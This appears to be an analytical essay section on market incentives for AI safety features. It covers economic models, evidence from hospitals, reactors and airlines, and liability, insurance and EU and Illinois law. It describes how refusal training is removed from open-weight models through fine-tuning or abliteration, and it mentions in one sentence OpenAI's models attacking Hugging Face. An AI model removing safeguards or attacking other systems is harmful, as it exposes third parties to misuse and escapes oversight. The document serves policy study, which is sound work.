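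Competition penalizes skipping the check just as strongly when the borne loss is high. At $800 per incident, a company without competitors could skip the check and still earn 42 cents on each refund. But if Careful charges $1.07, Quick loses a cent on each refund by matching that price. Competition therefore pushes both firms towards whatever is cheapest for them, and the size of the borne loss determines whether that includes the check.

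Buyers can also change the result if they can tell which seller runs the check. Suppose each incident costs Quick $200 and the retailer $400. A retailer who knows that only Careful runs the check compares Careful's price of $1.05 with $1.06 for Quick, which is its $1.02 price plus four cents of expected damage, and chooses Careful. Without that knowledge, the retailer compares only the prices and chooses Quick. Advertising the check may not help Careful, because Quick could claim to run one too.

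Rare disasters are harder to deter. Suppose the incident happens once in ten million refunds and does $1 million of damage, so the average damage is still ten cents per refund. A firm with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, even if a court holds it liable for all the damage. Its expected loss is two cents per refund, so it will skip the five-cent check.

### Tsoy's model of one provider and several firms

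Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what profit-seeking companies would spend on safety when one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
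2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

In this model of competition, everyone looks ahead at each step to what the others will do next. Safety training here means collecting examples and training on them, so the model applies better to refusal training than to approval steps or monitoring.

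The cost of producing one unit, such as one booking, is

*a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when training is poor, and *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. The exponent *β* measures how quickly more data helps. (These letters are Tsoy's, and his *b* has nothing to do with the share of blocked tasks in the keep-or-remove rule.) If *b* is ten cents and *β* is 0.5, accidents add one cent per booking with 100 examples and a tenth of a cent with 10,000. Cutting the cost of accidents to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

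The effective amount combines both parties' efforts, roughly as

*n* = *k* + *x*^*ρ*

where *k* is the number of examples the firm collects and *x* the number the provider collects. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

A firm keeps adding data until another example costs as much as it saves. It therefore aims for a total of

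(*β* · *b* · *A* / *λ*)^(1 / (1 + *β*))

where *λ* is the cost of one example and *A* is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by a dollar. If the provider has already supplied part of this total, the firm collects only the rest.

Competition works through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of its new customers come from other agencies. Winning those customers is a gain for the agency, but an equal loss for its rivals, so the industry gains nothing from the switch. Tsoy therefore finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

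Still, more competition doesn't necessarily bring more safety. Tsoy gives formulas rather than numbers, so the table shows results calculated with *β* at 0.5 and products that are close substitutes (0.8 on his scale from 0 to 1). The safety level of a firm without rivals is set at 100. The results apply when the firms add at least some data of their own.

| Market | Level each firm chooses | Level that maximises industry profit |
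|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 100 | 100 |
| Two close rivals | 90 | 64 |
| Five close rivals | 67 | 28 |

Five rivals each choose more than twice the level that would be best for them as a group, but a third less than a firm with no rivals would choose. Safety data is a fixed cost, and a firm that shares its market with four others has fewer bookings to spread it over. Tsoy acknowledges that stronger competition can lower total investment by reducing firms' profits.

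The provider has a different problem, which is that it gets only part of the savings from the data it collects. Each example helps every firm, so its investment becomes more valuable as the number of firms grows, but it must bargain with each firm over the savings. With equal bargaining power, *ρ* at 0.5 and subscription fees, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token, as most providers do, and serves five close rivals, it collects about an eighth. The firms would gladly pay it to collect more, but they can't pay jointly because each one bargains with it separately.

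As long as firms add their own data, the provider's shortfall doesn't make their products less safe, because each firm makes up the difference itself. This wastes money, since several firms do the same work. Firms that use an open-weight model are in a similar position, because they have to collect any data beyond the model's basic training themselves. When the provider invests so much that firms add nothing, its choice alone sets the level of safety. That level can rise as more firms join the market, which partly offsets the decline in the table.

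### What the result depends on

Tsoy assumes that firms bear losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputations, and *b* includes these losses. When *β* is 0.5, halving *b* lowers the firms' target by 37%, and if *b* is zero they collect nothing. The model's result is therefore consistent with the example of Quick and Careful, except that safety declines gradually instead of disappearing at a threshold.

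He also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful. He treats the balance between safety and usefulness as already settled, without denying the alignment tax. In his account, firms want the model that costs them least overall, and extra data always brings them closer to it. This seems reasonable for a travel agency, but if a harmful answer costs the firm nothing, a model that gives such answers can count as perfectly trained. The assumption also doesn't hold for a laboratory whose benign questions the model refuses, since more refusal data could easily make that problem worse.

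Tsoy states that his model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. A chatbot's bad legal advice fits that description much better than help with a biological weapon.

Tsoy also assumes that all firms start with the same costs, and that the language model's cost advantage is too small for any firm to use it to drive the others out. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but they exclude the process by which, according to the selection argument, cheaper, less safe firms will take over the market. His result therefore shows what established firms would choose, but can't show which kinds of firm would survive.

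His measure of the public good is also narrow. It counts profits and customers' benefits from the product but not the harm that accidents do to customers. With five close rivals, the firms choose more safety than is best by this measure. An appendix adds the missing harm, which usually strengthens the case for safety. But it can also weaken the case, because safer models lower costs, so firms sell more, and some accidents happen however good the training is.

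### Why a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring conclusion about the same supply chain. Their basic model has one provider and one specialist, who adapts the provider's model for a particular use. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. The provider and specialist then agree how to split the revenue. Finally, the provider sets the product's safety level, and the specialist can raise it.

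In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each of the two companies pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The provider can now add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work, so the product's safety falls slightly, to 0.49. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, and a badly chosen one could cut it by a quarter. Minimums below 0.375 change nothing.

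Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, then for any split that gives both sides a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety. They also simulated companies that invest in both performance and safety. With one provider and three specialists, a safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the provider prevented this.

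Safety rules that bind both companies can raise their profits. In the simple version, suppose the provider must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must bring it to 1. Compared with no rule, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. A mutual promise wouldn't achieve this, because each company bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only half the extra revenue. Once the provider had done its part, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

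Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, a firm that receives a poorly trained model makes up the whole shortfall because accidents would cost it money, so a rule that requires less than the firm already wants changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so a provider that did nothing would have an unsafe product that sells badly. The rule forces the specialist to fill the gap, so the provider does less.

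It also matters when the two sides agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, firms settle the fee after seeing the provider's work, so they pay less if the work is worse. In the other model, the two sides fix their shares beforehand, and the provider keeps its half even if it does nothing.

Which model is closer to reality probably depends on the safety feature. A deployer can often add its own input check when the provider has none, much as Tsoy's firms do. Weak refusals are harder to repair, so fewer fine-tuners will repair them unless forced to. Neither model covers the case that worries people most, in which safety brings no financial benefit. Tsoy's firms save money by being safer, and Laufer and colleagues' companies sell more. Without those benefits, nobody in either model would invest in safety unless a rule required it.

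### English hospitals that competed on price

Evidence from other industries can show whether competition has these effects in practice. In 1991 the UK government created an "internal market" in the National Health Service, in which hospitals competed for contracts mainly on price. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) used this change to test how competition affected care that buyers couldn't easily judge.

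The researchers measured quality by the death rate among patients admitted with heart attacks. An earlier version of their study, from 2003, describes the design. Competition depended on how many other hospitals were within 30 minutes' drive, which they measured in three ways. It also varied over time, because the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If competition affected quality, the difference in death rates between hospitals with many neighbours and those with few should have changed with the policy.

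Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates and shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues conclude that these hospitals cut the quality that nobody measured while improving what buyers could see. The trade publication Hospital Healthcare reports that the decline in quality more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology.

This is close to a pure case of the multitask problem. Waiting times were easy to measure, so a hospital that shortened them could demonstrate the improvement. A slightly higher death rate among heart-attack patients was hard for a buyer to notice, and the hospital would have lost few contracts over it. Patients could hardly compare hospitals in an emergency.

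The effect of competition seems to depend partly on how prices are set. Under later English reforms, the government set hospital prices, so hospitals could compete only on quality. Research on markets with fixed prices has generally found that competition improves hospitals' performance. A hospital that can't offer a lower price gains less from cutting spending on care.

### Nuclear plants that earned nothing while shut

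The result was very different in American nuclear power. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based largely on their costs. The new owners had to sell at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

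Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same period at those they kept. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes common to all reactors, such as new national rules. If events fell by three per year at sold reactors and by two at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer event per year. The estimate can be misleading if safety in the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without the sales.

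Safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, lower radiation exposure for workers, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output at the sold reactors rose by ten percentage points over the same period, so the safety improvement didn't come from running the plants less.

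Hausman's explanation is that unsafe plants lose money. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner earns a large margin on every hour of operation and nothing when it is shut. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, a week's shutdown would cost its owner about $3.4 million, plus repairs. The regulated utilities had less to lose because they could recover much of their costs through their prices. Maintenance that prevents accidents also keeps the plant running, so reliability, which buyers reward, and safety, which they can't see, support each other.

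Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of earlier research on initiating events, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is in some doubt, but Lei and Tsai's results don't suggest that competition made reactors less safe.

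Hausman also notes limits to the results. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so the study assumes that it rises and falls with smaller events. Owners don't bear the full cost of a major accident, since the law limits their liability. The explanation also relies on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner might keep running it and lose nothing. A company that expects to close its plant soon has less future income to protect, so it may skip repairs.

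### Airlines with thin margins

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable firms take more risks by studying 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated how each airline's accident rate depended on its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of sales) in the previous year. An accident can itself reduce profits, so using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking that effect for an effect of profits on safety.

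Accidents are rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year in the sample, so Rose used a method suited to small counts. In her model the expected number of accidents is

departures × e^(sum of the effects)

where the effects include the margin, the length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, whether it flew in Alaska, and the year. The coefficient on the margin was −0.969. Raising the margin by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in the data, therefore lowers the accident rate by about 7.4%. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

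The main estimate is only moderately certain, with a standard error of 0.537. The result may also arise because some managers are better than others at both profit and safety. Rose checked for this by comparing each airline with its own average over time, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. This makes a causal link more plausible, though the study has no sudden policy change like the sale of the reactors.

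The effect was strongest among smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose also found that, for less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports among small airlines. Among large airlines, more profitable ones reported more incidents, but they may have had more or reported them more faithfully. Rose suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, either of which would make their safety spending depend less on current profits.

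Thin margins are different from competition. The United States ended economic regulation of its airlines in 1978, and Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. In a separate paper, Rose explains that economists before deregulation had argued that airlines competed on service because they couldn't compete on price. Airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Savage, a transport economist, attributes this to market failures that leave mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety, when in theory they should offer a choice.

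In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when they did much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university that announced the study. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Perhaps an airline just short of its goal has the most to gain from a small saving, though Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target. If his findings are right, a firm's profit margin alone is a poor predictor of whether it will drop its safeguards.

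### What the industries share

In all three industries, safety held up better where a lapse soon cost the operator money.

| Industry | What buyers rewarded | What poor safety cost the operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Little, because buyers could hardly see it | Higher death rates with more competition |
| American reactors after their sale | Electricity | All sales during a shutdown | No sign of a decline, and perhaps an improvement |
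| American airlines, 1957–86 | Service, then also low fares | Damaged aircraft, claims and higher insurance premiums | No rise in risk after deregulation, but more accidents at less profitable airlines |

Insurers and regulators can impose the loss even if customers know nothing about safety procedures. An insurer can raise an airline's premium, and a regulator can close a reactor. In the case of hospitals, no one both noticed the extra deaths and penalized the hospitals for them.

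Approval steps for refunds and resistance to hijacking are AI safety features that meet this condition, because the deployer bears much of the loss and is likely to notice it. On this evidence, price competition should do little harm to such features and might strengthen them. A filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a weapon is more like heart-attack care in the 1990s, but its failures are harder to detect, because the deployer may never learn that the harm happened, whereas hospitals knew which patients had died.

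### Where the comparison with AI fails

Safety regulators oversaw all the reactors and airlines, so these studies show only how competition affects safety where the law sets a minimum. Airlines had to satisfy federal inspectors both before and after 1978, and Hausman warns that weaker safety rules might undo the result for reactors. Most shops with an AI support agent have no inspector who checks whether their filters are on.

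A fault in a reactor also tends to stop the reactor, whereas removing an AI filter or an approval step lets the system answer more requests and finish sooner. The closest AI equivalent to a reactor shutdown came when OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after its models attacked Hugging Face. A leading developer can lose valuable time through a safety failure, much as a plant owner can, but a small deployer can usually restart its software the same day.

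Safety is also harder to measure in AI than in aviation. An airline can't easily hide a crash, and Rose could count accidents over 30 years using one definition. Nobody has a comparable count of incidents among AI deployers, so insurers and researchers can't compare deployers that use a given safeguard with those that don't. Many of the worst harms would also be difficult to trace to one company. If someone plans a fraud with the help of three models, it may be impossible to tell which one mattered.

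Hausman's warning about plants near closure may apply to many AI businesses from the start. A reactor's owner has a costly asset and expects years of income from it, but someone who rents a server and downloads an open-weight model has little to lose and can start again under another name. The loss a business itself bears will often be lowest for the businesses most burdened by the filter's flat fee.

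AI developers can sometimes redesign a safeguard until it costs very little to run, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, but a hospital can't do that with heart-attack care. A developer then has a financial reason to keep the safeguard even if it would bear only a small loss from an incident. If the check in the first example cost a tenth of a cent instead of five cents, Careful would have lower costs than Quick whenever an incident cost Quick more than $10.

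## Liability, contracts and law that make removal costly

Under the keep-or-remove rule, a deployer weighs what a safety feature costs against the losses it saves the deployer. A court or an insurer can change that decision by raising *L*, the loss the deployer bears from an incident. A provider or a law can take the decision away from the deployer, and an audit can show outsiders that a feature has been removed. Most of these measures work best on large companies and rented models, and much less well on a small firm that edits an open-weight model.

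### What providers control

A shop that rents a model can't remove the model's refusals or the provider's classifiers, however much that would save. The provider also knows far better than any shop what these features are worth, because it sees enough incidents to estimate the risk. If a shop making 10,000 requests a month would have a certain kind of incident once in eight years, a provider serving 10,000 such shops would see about 100 a month.

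But a provider could also drop a classifier for all 10,000 shops at once. The provider controls only what runs on its own servers, so each shop still decides whether to keep its own filter and its approval step for refunds.

Contracts extend the provider's influence a little further. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off Azure's filters. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 require customers to include human review when they automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit and employment. A lender that broke this rule might lose its account and have to spend $20,000 on moving to another supplier. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the expected loss would be $2,000. At 50 cents a review, the lender would save that much after 4,000 applications, so the rule would deter only a small lender. The chance of detection may be even lower, because OpenAI can see what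 its model writes but not whether anyone at the lender reads it.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the licence is its only means of stopping people from removing the refusals. The developer can forbid removal, but it can't see who does it on their own computer.

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, even gives some developers a reason to leave such a term out. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the law, developers of open-source models needn't write certain technical documentation or appoint an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. To qualify, they must let anyone use and modify the model, with no restrictions except terms about attribution and passing on the same licence. A developer whose licence banned abliteration would therefore lose the exemption, though it could keep it while verifying people's identity before they download the model. The exemption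 doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the law classes as posing "systemic risk", so their developers have no exemption to lose by adding the ban.

### Paying for what an AI system did

Some businesses have had to pay for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that was written partly with AI and cited nonexistent sources.

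A careful human reviewer would probably have caught both mistakes, but payouts this small don't always justify paying for one. The Air Canada award was about US$600, which would pay for 1,200 reviews at 50 cents each. If the chatbot made such a mistake less than once in 1,200 conversations, paying each claim would cost the airline less than having a person review every conversation. Bad publicity presumably cost the airline more than the award did.

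In January 2026 two developers, Google and Character.AI, also agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots, which play fictional characters, for harm to their children, including suicides. These cases concern safety features more directly, because the families complained about what the chatbots would say to a child. But the companies didn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't use the settlement to estimate *L*, and a settlement doesn't establish what a court would have decided.

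In all these cases the injured party knew which company to blame, but the victim of a fraud planned with an abliterated model rarely would.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance normally lowers the loss a company bears, because the insurer pays part of a claim. Many policies used to cover AI without mentioning it. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers increasingly state whether they cover AI, and that they more often exclude it than promise to cover it.

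In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes an exclusion, optional for insurers, that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The definition of generative AI is broad enough to include any language model. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use three such forms.

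An exclusion can make a deployer more careful. Allowing for wrongly blocked requests, Amazon's content filter was worth keeping in the earlier example if an incident cost the shop more than $3,400. If a claim costs $20,000 and the shop's policy leaves it to pay the first $1,000, an insured shop saves money by dropping the filter. A shop whose policy excludes AI has to pay the full $20,000, so it should keep the filter. (This ignores any rise in the premium after a claim.)

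But businesses gain nothing under the exclusions by keeping a safety feature. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a narrower form limited to personal and advertising injury, applies to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for businesses that use filters or human review. An insurer that has excluded the risk has little reason to ask about filters or charge less to businesses that have them. If a small business without cover goes bankrupt, the victim may receive no compensation.

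A policy that covered AI only while human review stayed in place would do more for safety, because the shop would lose its cover if it ended the review, and the insurer would have a reason to check. But general liability policies cover harm to other people, so neither approach would change what the shop loses when its own agent pays out a wrong refund.

### Laws on oversight and modified models

Several laws now deal with safety features directly, but in December 2026 some of the most relevant duties hadn't yet begun.

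| Rule | What it protects | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU human-oversight duty | Oversight hooks | Suppliers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Begins on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU duties for modified general-purpose models | Mostly documentation | Fine-tuners who use very large amounts of computing | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
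| EU ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring | Suppliers, and people who use a system to make such material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety practices that developers publish | Developers of the most advanced models | Begins on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

#### Human oversight in the EU

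Article 14 of the AI Act will prevent some businesses from ending human oversight. Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to design them so that a person can oversee them in use, override their results and stop them. Under a related article, deployers will have to assign that oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but probably not a shop's AI refund agent.

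These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that people will wait longer for important safeguards.

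A system that reaches the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that sells recruitment software therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and avoid redesigning it afterwards.

Suppliers can also decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The supplier has to document and register its decision, and the exception never applies to systems that profile people.

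Where the duty does apply, it can require a reviewer but can't prevent the approval fatigue that Anthropic described among Claude Code users.

#### Fine-tuners and the one-third threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. A fine-tuner becomes responsible for a modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuner used more than a third as much computing power as it took to train the original.

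The Commission notes that computing is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters about the same, so the test comes down roughly to

*t* / *T* > 1/3

where *t* is the amount of text used for fine-tuning and *T* the amount used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The fine-tuning runs in which Fraser and colleagues weakened refusals used 14,624 examples up to five times. At 200 tokens per example, that comes to about 15 million tokens, or roughly 1/340,000 of the threshold. Abliteration needs almost no training, so the test misses nearly everyone who removes refusals, whether by accident or on purpose.

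The Commission's underlying criterion is broader than the test. Removing the refusals from a very powerful model could well change its systemic risk, and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains that the significance of a change depends on the individual case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high enough to spare most fine-tuners, and presents this as support for innovation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. (The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026 instead of July 2025, which could be a slip or a sign of a newer version.)

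Even a fine-tuner above the threshold would mostly have to produce documents that describe the changes, summarise the new training data and set out a copyright policy. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a fine-tuner also takes on the duties for systemic risk if the original model posed such a risk. Those duties include assessing and reducing the risk, so they could stop a fine-tuner from discarding refusals. But few businesses that want to save money on a support agent will use enough computing to cross the threshold.

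#### The EU's ban on intimate images without consent

The new ban comes much closer to requiring particular safety features. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may supply an AI system in the EU that is meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they could foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection among possible safeguards.

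Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers an image generator without safeguards risks a fine, even if it might otherwise never have paid for the harm. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act applies the lower of the two limits to small businesses, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover risks at most €140,000.

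The ban is less effective for open-weight models because it covers unintended uses only if people can get the material without "significant technical modification". A developer may well have complied if its image model produces such pictures only after someone edits the weights. Whoever publishes the edited version could be breaking the law, but an anonymous hobbyist is hard to fine and might argue that a free upload isn't commercial supply. A deployer that uses a badly protected model only for lawful work doesn't break the ban.

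The regulation also makes missing safeguards easier for officials to find. The EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep relevant records and give it access to their AI systems, and it can appoint independent auditors. But it mainly supervises companies that build products on their own models, and national authorities supervise most other deployers.

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois relies mostly on disclosure. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act will require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report significant safety incidents, and it will legally protect employees who raise concerns. California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent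 auditor every year.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send both to state officials.

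This could make price competition between large developers less dangerous, because a developer that quietly stopped running a classifier it had promised would risk a bad audit. But if developers largely write their own safety frameworks, they could lower that risk by promising less.

The law doesn't apply to smaller companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its larger duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027. A ten-person company that fine-tunes models needs no audit even if its model no longer refuses any requests, and neither does a small company that drops its approval step.

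Other American proposals also focus on large developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license independent organisations to audit these developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### Duties for companies that host modified models

Some people who work in counterterrorism want legal duties at each stage of a model's supply chain, including for websites that share modified models and companies that run them for customers. A hosting company might have to find out who is using an abliterated model at scale, and why. They also want developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before releasing the weights, and to publish the results.

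At present, EU guidance mostly doesn't hold websites responsible for the models that others upload to them. If a developer uploads a model to such a website, the Commission treats the developer as responsible for it under the rules for general-purpose models. But other laws can apply to intermediaries. On the day the ban on intimate images took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of apps that make such images.

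Hosts are a practical place to intervene because a few accounts receive most of the downloads of models with weakened safeguards. Checking the models that openly advertise missing safeguards would also be fairly cheap. Judging 440 answers from each of the 8,608 repositories found in 2025, at 2.2 cents an answer, would cost about $83,000, plus the cost of running the models. Doing the same for all of the roughly two million models on the site would cost about $19 million. A host would therefore be tempted to rely on labels, and people who wanted to avoid attention could stop labelling their models.

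Supporters of open models have reasons to object to a duty on hosts. It would give a few large companies more power to decide what is acceptable, which the abliteration developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann already complains about. Stricter hosts could also make unprotected models harder for researchers to share or run. Dombrowski and colleagues needed such models to measure what refusal training does. Security firms might have to explain their work to a host before testing a client's defences. Many organisations choose open-weight models for privacy or independence and wouldn't want a host to inspect their work.

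A duty to check large customers would avoid some of these problems, because a university or security firm could identify itself and continue. A duty to delete modified models would affect everyone who shares them openly, and people could move the files to a website in another country. Neither duty would affect someone who already has a copy and runs it on their own computer.
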